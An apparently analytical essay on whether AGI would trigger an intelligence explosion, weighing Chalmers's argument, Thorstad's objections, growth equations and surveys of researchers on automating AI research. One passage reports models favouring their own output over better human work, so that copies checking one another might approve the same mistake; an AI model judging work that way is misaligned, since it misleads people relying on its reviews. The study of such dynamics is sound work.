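An AGI performs about as well as people, so it isn't an ultraintelligent machine, and Good doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. His argument also shows at most that each machine could improve on itself, not by how much. Improvements that keep getting smaller can go on forever without adding up to a dramatic gain.

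### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to fill both gaps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly an AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
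3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. So an explosion that took 30 years would fit his argument, although many people use the word for something much quicker.

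For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain exactly has the same limitation. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading models this way, so the second premise looks fairly safe.

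The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This holds that any gain in a system's intelligence brings a matching gain in its ability to design other intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence explodes, reaching more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still designs a better one, but there is no explosion because intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

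Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, but he defends it in a few sentences. He thinks a 10% increase in ability would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer although, in Chalmers's view, his design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's. Replying two years later to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

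The Turing example is weak evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that it is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't even link intelligence to skill at designing computers.

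Chalmers gives a better version of the argument, which doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. An explosion could therefore also disappoint if machines became vastly better at programming without becoming much better at anything else. Chalmers names wisdom as an ability that might lag behind.

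He also thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people will lack the will to bring it about or will actively prevent it. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### What an AGI gains without becoming cleverer

Even an AGI no more intelligent than its makers would have large advantages over them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path to artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists six. Machines can take in and produce information faster, think faster when they have more computing power, and hold more in working memory. They can move to better hardware. Developers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned on the job, and the copies can share what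 each learns afterwards.

Suppose an AGI is as good as one human researcher. If it works day and night, it puts in 168 hours a week instead of 40, or 4.2 times as many. If it also runs at ten times human speed, it does the work of 42 people, and a thousand copies do the work of 42,000.

The number of copies could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows at least tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down from 11.25. Ten more years of tenfold growth would allow 10 billion copies for each one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect a given AI workload to become at least four times cheaper to run each year.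 A job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They warn that all these rates are uncertain, and that better models may need more computing power.

Ord calls this kind of growth an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, because it produces more work rather than more intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also use some of their time to become more intelligent.

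But 42,000 researchers don't make discoveries 42,000 times as fast as one, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same equipment. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. In Epoch AI's office tests, models preferred their own output to better human work, so a thousand copies checking one another's work might all approve the same mistake.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

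Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that they would then improve quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues that new ideas get harder to find as research proceeds. He compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each fish takes longer to catch because the ones near the surface that bite at anything are caught first.

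Plenty of evidence supports this. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the research effort needed to keep that up grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom used the same trend to argue that machines would get easier to improve as they became more capable, but he assumed that effort stayed roughly constant, which is inconsistent with these figures.

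Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this would matter much once machines did the work. A company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many for the same cost after little more than a year. Human institutions took four decades to increase their number of researchers by a similar factor.

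That is a strong reply, though slightly too generous. As they acknowledge, "at the same cost" isn't quite right, because part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending. Without the extra spending, the increase would take about two years. Another part comes from better algorithms, which come from the research that is supposed to be getting harder. Thorstad also replies that the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. The outcome therefore depends on whether research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and we can't determine that for AI from Moore's law alone.

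Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady improvements in performance. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

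But this depends partly on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers noted that almost any measure of intelligence that makes his argument work can be rescaled so that the argument fails. It is more useful to ask what machines at each level can do, and in particular how much they can add to AI research.

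### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If machines could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but the last tenth took as long as before, the whole job would get done only ten times faster. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and nobody expects all of those to speed up a thousandfold.

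Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. New ideas need testing, and the tests often become larger as models grow. Experiments also use the same chips as the artificial researchers, so a company that ran a million of these researchers might have too little computing power left to test their ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that better researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully.

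If a bottleneck held research to ten times its current speed, a decade of progress would still fit into a year, and most people would call that an explosion. But research would get no faster until somebody removed the bottleneck, and Good's argument requires it to keep getting faster.

Physical limits are the weakest of these objections because, although they must stop the growth of intelligence somewhere, they give no reason to expect it to stop near the human level. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and denser chips are hard to cool, but a brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level thought is evidently possible on far less power than today's chips use.

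### Where on the S-curve?

Many technologies follow an S-curve, so their rapid growth ends in a plateau. Airliners became faster for decades, but today's fly at about the same speed as those of the early 1960s. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to population growth that reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations later expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

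Ord agrees that any real explosion would probably end in a plateau, but replies that a growth model can still be right about the steep part of the curve, which might cover a very large range of ability. Computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, a total increase of more than 30 billion times. An engineer who said in 1970 that this growth must level off would have been right in principle but would have badly underestimated how much growth was still to come.

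S-curves are good evidence that an intelligence explosion would eventually level off, but not that it would do so before reaching superintelligence. Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the claim, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that falling research productivity may not be a serious obstacle to progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Reaching superintelligence might not require much more than that if human ability covers only a narrow range.

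### Is intelligence in the machine or around it?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later devised the ARC tests, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human brain is good at human problems in a human body, and most of what people can do comes from language, tools, books and institutions that earlier generations built. A better brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as people with extremely high IQ scores rarely achieve far more than others. Civilisation improves itself, but Chollet thought its progress was roughly steady despite ever more resources going into research.

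Chollet seems right that one brilliant program in a basement would not outpace the rest of the world. But surroundings can't fully explain intelligence, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home never learns algebra. Language models also start with much of civilisation's written knowledge. And a million AGIs that wrote papers, built tools and checked one another's results would be more like a new civilisation than a lone genius. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger against an explosion inside a single machine than against one in a large population of them.

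Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". Suppose a model were trained on as much text as today's models, but the text included only pre-Newtonian science. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If machines mostly recombine human concepts, they may need to form new ones by observing and testing the physical world, at the speed of ordinary experiments.

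### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues' rough standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. They describe four ways to reach superintelligence from an AGI with roughly median human ability.

**Scaling** means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Performance has often improved predictably with all three, but high-quality human text may run out this decade, and developers would then have to rely more on simulations and model-generated data. Scaling could lead to superintelligence even if no single model rose above human level. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of very fast human-level systems would together be superintelligent.

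**New paradigms** are changes in how AI works, such as different learning methods or chips that behave more like neurons. They are nearly impossible to forecast. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

**Many agents** could form something like a company or a market of machines. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can't talk to thousands of people at once, but an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. Much of the strength of human groups comes from specialisation, though, and nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models would gain from specialising.

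**Recursive self-improvement** can work through better code and chips, through knowledge that later systems reuse, or through a division of labour that frees resources for further growth. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, showed how the second can work. It became superhuman at chess by playing against itself and learning from the results, with no change to its basic design. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that self-improvement could stall for lack of a comparable test of general ability, especially once machines surpass the people who grade their answers.

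Only recursive self-improvement is an explosion in Good's sense. The other three routes could lead to superintelligence at a steady pace, with people still directing the work. Superintelligence is therefore somewhat more likely than an explosion. In practice the four routes would overlap, since a better paradigm would make scaling cheaper and larger groups of agents could do more research.

### AGI and an explosion can come apart

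AGI and an intelligence explosion are separate events, so there are four possible combinations.

| Outcome | What would have to happen | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and an explosion | AGIs do AI research well, and their gains outpace the growing difficulty of the work over many generations. | The proportionality thesis has little direct support. |
| AGI but no explosion | AGIs add research labour, but harder problems, slow experiments or a shortage of chips absorb most of the benefit. | Millions of extra researchers would have to make only a modest difference. |
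| An explosion that starts without AGI | Systems that are excellent at AI research, but too uneven to count as AGI, build better successors. | Good research may require the general judgement that such systems lack. |
| Neither | Progress stalls below human level, or people stop it. | AI is still improving quickly, and a ban would need wide cooperation. |

Chalmers noted in 2010 that a system with much less general intelligence than a human could lead to superintelligence if it could design something better than itself. He considered this only a possibility, because humans were the only clear example of designers who might manage it. It looks more realistic now, because current models are far better at programming than at long-term memory, and companies are trying to automate AI research directly instead of waiting for AGI. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin before AGI exists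 and then produce it.

The evidence so far also gives reason for caution about that outcome. In Owen and Bye's test, recent models were far worse than people at inventing a new method. And an explosion in research ability might not spread to other skills, as Chalmers's point about wisdom suggests.

AGI without an intelligence explosion is also a serious possibility. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects may be as large as the internet's but slow enough for societies to adapt. That could be true even of an AGI if it mainly made existing kinds of work cheaper.

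### What researchers think of the argument

The best-known survey evidence comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences to judge the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought this version of the explosion argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17% thought it "likely", 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% thought it "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely".

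Grace's group repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and each time slightly more than half of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being right. Opinion had barely shifted despite enormous changes in AI. The question is about a future in which AI already does nearly all research, so a researcher could accept the argument and still expect no intelligence explosion soon. It is also about the speed of technology in general, which could rise tenfold without producing a superintelligence.

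For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies and nine were at universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it were the natural result of this automation, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the companies.

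These figures are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who thought the subject silly had less reason to accept. The difference between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they have a professional and financial interest in believing that their work will transform the world.

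The intelligence explosion has become a more respectable subject. Chalmers complained in 2010 that people discussed it mostly on internet forums and in popular books. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the names of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

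## Could progress really run to infinity at a finite date?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in which world population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Progress in AI almost certainly won't reach infinity either, but the equations behind such forecasts help show how fast it could become and what would slow it down.

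### Why the population curve failed

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the past 2,000 years and fitted a hyperbola to them. Their formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In 1960, with 67 years left, it gives 2.7 billion people, not far from the true figure of about 3 billion. With ten years left it gives 18 billion, and with one year left it gives 179 billion.

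They expected such a curve because people can communicate and cooperate, which might help a larger population cope better with its surroundings and grow faster still. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

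Several mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the paper absurd, yet its formula predicted world population well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that its forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than many demographers' own. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population began to fall below the formula's forecasts only around 1993, halfway to the predicted date.

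In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), Cohen says that von Foerster's analysis was right but stopped being valid almost immediately, because the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The boom had come mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and those couldn't keep falling at the same pace. People then chose to have fewer children, and the birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

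*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some form of control to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster's paper suggested cutting the average family to a little over two children.

A feedback loop can match the data for centuries and then break because one of its links depends on something the equation leaves out. For population, the weak link ran from better living conditions to more surviving children. The corresponding link in AI research, from better software to more research labour, looks stronger because a company with more efficient software can run more copies on the same chips within hours. But the company, or a government, could still decide to use those copies for something other than research.

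### One equation, three kinds of growth

The simplest model of this kind of feedback is

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the thing that grows, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a positive constant, and p measures how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is less than 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, it stays the same, which is exponential growth. If p is greater than 1, the rate rises with A, and A follows a hyperbola to infinity at the finite date

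T = 1/((p − 1) × k × A₀^(p − 1)),

where A₀ is the starting level. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year.

| p | Percentage growth rate as A rises | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Rises | 2 | 10 | Infinite |

Von Foerster's curve is very close to the case where p is 2, because its growth rate is nearly proportional to the number of people. Ord notes that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found roughly this relationship over the past million years of human history.

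Any p above 1 gives a singularity, but it may be very far off. With the same starting growth of 10% a year and p at 1.01, the singularity is 1,000 years away. So we can't tell much about when anything dramatic would happen just from knowing that growth is hyperbolic.

### When AI does the research

To apply this to research, economists often start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

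dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Lambda (λ) measures the returns to research labour. If it is 0.9, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.87 times as fast instead of twice as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so if the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances.

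Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures the efficiency of AI software. The amount of labour is then C × A, where C is the available computing power, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If computing power stays fixed, this is the simple equation again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. So p is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when the returns ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, and the two conditions are equivalent.)

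If λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, then r is 1.5. Each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes only 81% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing forever. Estimates of the real r are too uncertain to establish whether it is above or below 1.

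### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published the most vivid version of this argument in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI has taken over the research needed to keep this going. After the first doubling, the artificial researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total time is

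2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of the fourth year computers are infinitely fast.

The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the work of each doubling to be done in less time than the last. The tenth doubling ends about a day and a half before the deadline. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which the machines would have to design, manufacture and move onto a new generation of chips.

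Hans Moravec later found that progress could reach infinity at a finite date even if speeds didn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first step takes two years, all the steps together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, a thousand generations would take about 15 years and a million about 29, and the total would keep growing without limit, so there would be no finite date.

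Ord adds that familiar obstacles would still apply, such as the increasing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law and the time it takes to produce new chips.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Much of the recent work on AI and growth treats anything faster than exponential growth as if it led to a singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this comes from assuming growth depends on a simple power of A. If the speed of growth is some other function, f(A), the time needed to gain a little more A is the size of that gain divided by f(A). Adding up all these times gives the date of the singularity:

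T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. If the sum is infinite, A keeps growing for ever without getting there.

If dA/dt = A × log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A would take infinitely long to reach infinity, so there is no singularity. If A starts at about 2.7, it is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. Research might follow this equation if each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for instance because they learned a little from one another.

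Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He therefore didn't expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Growth rates can rise quickly without progress reaching infinity at a finite date. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues. Ord calculates that the measure then follows e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. After a year it has grown more than a thousandfold, but it never becomes infinite.

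A hyperbola that reaches infinity after ten months can look much less dramatic than Ord's example, which has no singularity. The hyperbola's monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises to only 11% after one month and 12.5% after two. After nine months it has grown tenfold, while Ord's example has grown 57-fold. The hyperbola overtakes Ord's example only about two days before the end, so for most of the ten months Ord's example would change the world more.

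### Progress comes in steps

If growth were perfectly smooth, few equations would fall between exponential and singular growth, and Ord says he would regard those cases as little more than a footnote. But self-improvement happens in steps, because somebody has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, which gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to notice, but one cycle in AI research can take months.

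With the smooth equation dA/dt = A², a quantity that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year. If it instead rises by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It is still finite after five years because it has taken only five steps, each of which added a finite amount. Any other rule for the size of the yearly steps also gives a finite total at every date, as long as each step is finite.

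Reaching infinity therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, and Ord proves that there are exactly two conditions for this to happen. First, the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, must shrink towards zero fast enough for all the generation times to add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts. Second, the gains must add up to more than any finite amount, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

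Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each step multiplies A by 2^A, because the generation times add up to infinity. If the exponent of n rises from 1 to 1.01, so that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity after about 100 years, even if the nth step adds only 1/n to A.

Doubling time can't replace generation time here. In the yearly example, A multiplies by 1,807 in the fifth year, which means it doubles about every 34 days on average. The doubling time falls towards zero as the steps grow, but each generation still takes a year, so A remains finite at every date.

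By the same reasoning, the population could not have followed von Foerster's curve to the end, even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children. On a hyperbola like his, the doubling time is about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. With 18 months left, the population would have had to double in nine months, which is about the length of a pregnancy.

AI research has no such fixed biological delay, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring its generation times close to zero. Some improvement loops are long. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it, but that software contributes only a small part of the agent's research ability, so the gains would probably run out unless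 something else improved too. Ord concludes that an extreme explosion would by default produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

### What a fixed delay does

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a different model. They keep progress smooth but assume that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment delay, D. Jones's equation becomes

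dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1 − β) × (kA(t − D))^λ,

where A(t − D) is the software that developers had D months ago and c and k are constants. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software, but the size of the artificial workforce depends on the older version.

Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, no matter how large r is. Suppose the delay is three months. Everything that will determine the size of the workforce over the next three months has already happened, so the workforce and the progress it makes both stay finite during that time. The same holds for every three-month period after that. Li and colleagues also proved that progress does not reach infinity at a finite date when improvements arrive at random times, as long as the delay remains.

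The remaining growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become 1,000 times as efficient as at the start would be a million times as efficient about six months later, and a trillion times after another six.

Li and colleagues state two limits to the theorem. It applies only to a fixed delay, and a delay that shrank to zero fast enough could bring the singularity back, as Ord's conditions show. It also doesn't cover a system in which better software leads to more research through an instant route as well as a delayed one. The theorem alone therefore can't rule out a singularity driven by the quickest loops, so Ord's reason for expecting those loops to run out of gains is important.

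### A date with a spread

Even without a delay, the model doesn't have to give a definite date. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, but more often as software improves. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the result is a range of dates.

To illustrate this, they set λ − β at 0.39 and assumed that software efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If each idea improves efficiency by 1%, 90% of simulated histories reach it between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles efficiency, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. A few big breakthroughs make the date much harder to predict than many small ones do. These calculations also treat λ and β as known, though in practice they aren't.

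They also considered moving some of the artificial workforce to other tasks, such as safety research. Moving a fixed share only delays the singularity. But growth becomes merely exponential if the share rises with ability, reaching 47% when software is ten times as efficient as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as efficient. Choosing what the machines work on could therefore remove the infinity, just as choices about family size helped to remove the one in von Foerster's population forecast.

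### Ceilings, and the phases of an explosion

Something would also have to stop A from rising for ever. The most familiar way to model this is to add a term that is negligible at first and dominates later:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth levels off, giving the curve an S shape.

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, though many discussions assume it would continue until it reached them. Silicon chips may have a maximum efficiency far below what physics allows, and neural networks may fall well short of the best possible design. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down, or the first system in the chain may have some flaw that its successors inherit. Two explosions that started from different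 systems might therefore end at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead.

A minimum generation time has a different effect, because it limits how fast A can grow without limiting how high it can go. If every generation improves A by the same proportion and the generation time stops shrinking, super-exponential growth turns into ordinary exponential growth at a faster rate. This leads Ord to suggest four phases:

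0. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
1. AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink, and the growth rate climbs. Growth in this phase is super-exponential.
2. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth continues at a much faster exponential rate.
3. A approaches its ceiling, growth slows, and the curve levels off.

Suppose that each generation doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, A reaches infinity after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the two cases diverge after about 9.2 years and 24 generations, when A is about 17 million times its starting level. A then doubles every month, growing 4,096-fold each year, until it nears a ceiling.

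This seems the most plausible of the explosive scenarios, because it needs neither infinite speed nor infinite ability. But it assumes that each generation delivers the same proportional gain for 24 rounds or more, and the growing difficulty of research is a good reason to doubt that.

### Could incomes become infinite?

The models so far describe AI itself, but Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask whether the whole economy could have a singularity. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use the same terms.

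The first of their four examples is a Type I explosion. Machines do every task in producing goods, but technology still advances at a steady rate, g. If people invest a share s of output in more machines, the growth rate is g + s × A, where A is the level of technology, ignoring wear and tear. If g is 2% and s × A starts at 8%, the economy grows by 10% a year. After about 35 years, technology has doubled and the economy grows by 18% a year. After another doubling, it grows by 34%.

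In the second example, machines also do all the research. Their ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines. This gives a Type II explosion if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find.

The third example is more surprising because it produces a singularity when machines do only part of the work. In it, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and make reasonable use of existing knowledge. Output still becomes infinite in finite time, provided that doubling the level of technology raises output by more than about 41% with the same workers and machines. Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong, but credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. However, it depends on the strong assumption that enough automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. If each task is hard to replace with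 more of another, partial automation isn't enough.

The fourth example starts with a machine whose intelligence explodes to infinity. Incomes don't necessarily become infinite too, because output also needs physical work such as building and transport. They do so only if the machine can also make physical work endlessly more productive, or if the economy can do without physical work.

Aghion and colleagues consider that last requirement a serious obstacle. By their figures, the fastest computer of 2016 did about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second as the Colossus machine of 1943, yet economic growth had not sped up. Power stations improved far less over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. Essential tasks like power generation would be the bottlenecks. Incentives are also a problem. If part of each invention still needs human researchers,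 and machines make every invention obsolete almost at once, nobody can earn enough from an invention to pay those researchers.

More recent papers disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones thinks growth may well accelerate but expects "weak links" to slow it. He notes that people with desktop computers can use 100 million times as many transistors as they could in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive.

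Jones's comparison shows that huge progress in one input can have modest effects, but people still did most of the other work throughout that period. It is therefore weaker evidence about an economy in which machines could do nearly all of that work. The six-year figure is the time by which the equations must have stopped describing a real economy, not a forecast that incomes would be infinite by 2032.

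### What an infinity in a model means

Chan and colleagues, whose working paper supplied the values that Li and colleagues used, read the infinity in their model as Sandberg does, as the point where the model stops applying. (A few measures could reach infinity harmlessly, such as the average time between mistakes for a machine that stops making any.)

How useful such a model is depends on when it fails. Von Foerster's curve failed with half the time left, when the population had only about doubled. Growth is steeper in the example where software reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If that curve held until half the time was left, software would be about 6 times as efficient as at the start. It would be about 370 times as efficient if the curve held until a tenth of the time was left, and about 130,000 times if it held until the last hundredth, about five days.

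## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is already speeding up its own development. Outside researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. But nobody has shown that this speed-up reinforces itself strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

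People often confuse three claims about AI speeding up its own development. The first is that AI does more of the work, which might not make research much faster if the remaining tasks take as long as before. The second is that research goes faster, though its pace could rise once and then stay steady. The third is that each gain in AI's research ability brings the next one sooner. Only the third would be an explosion, and in the simplest model it requires a returns ratio, r, above 1.

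### What the laboratories count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Before June, OpenAI's agents had run for fewer total hours than its researchers worked.

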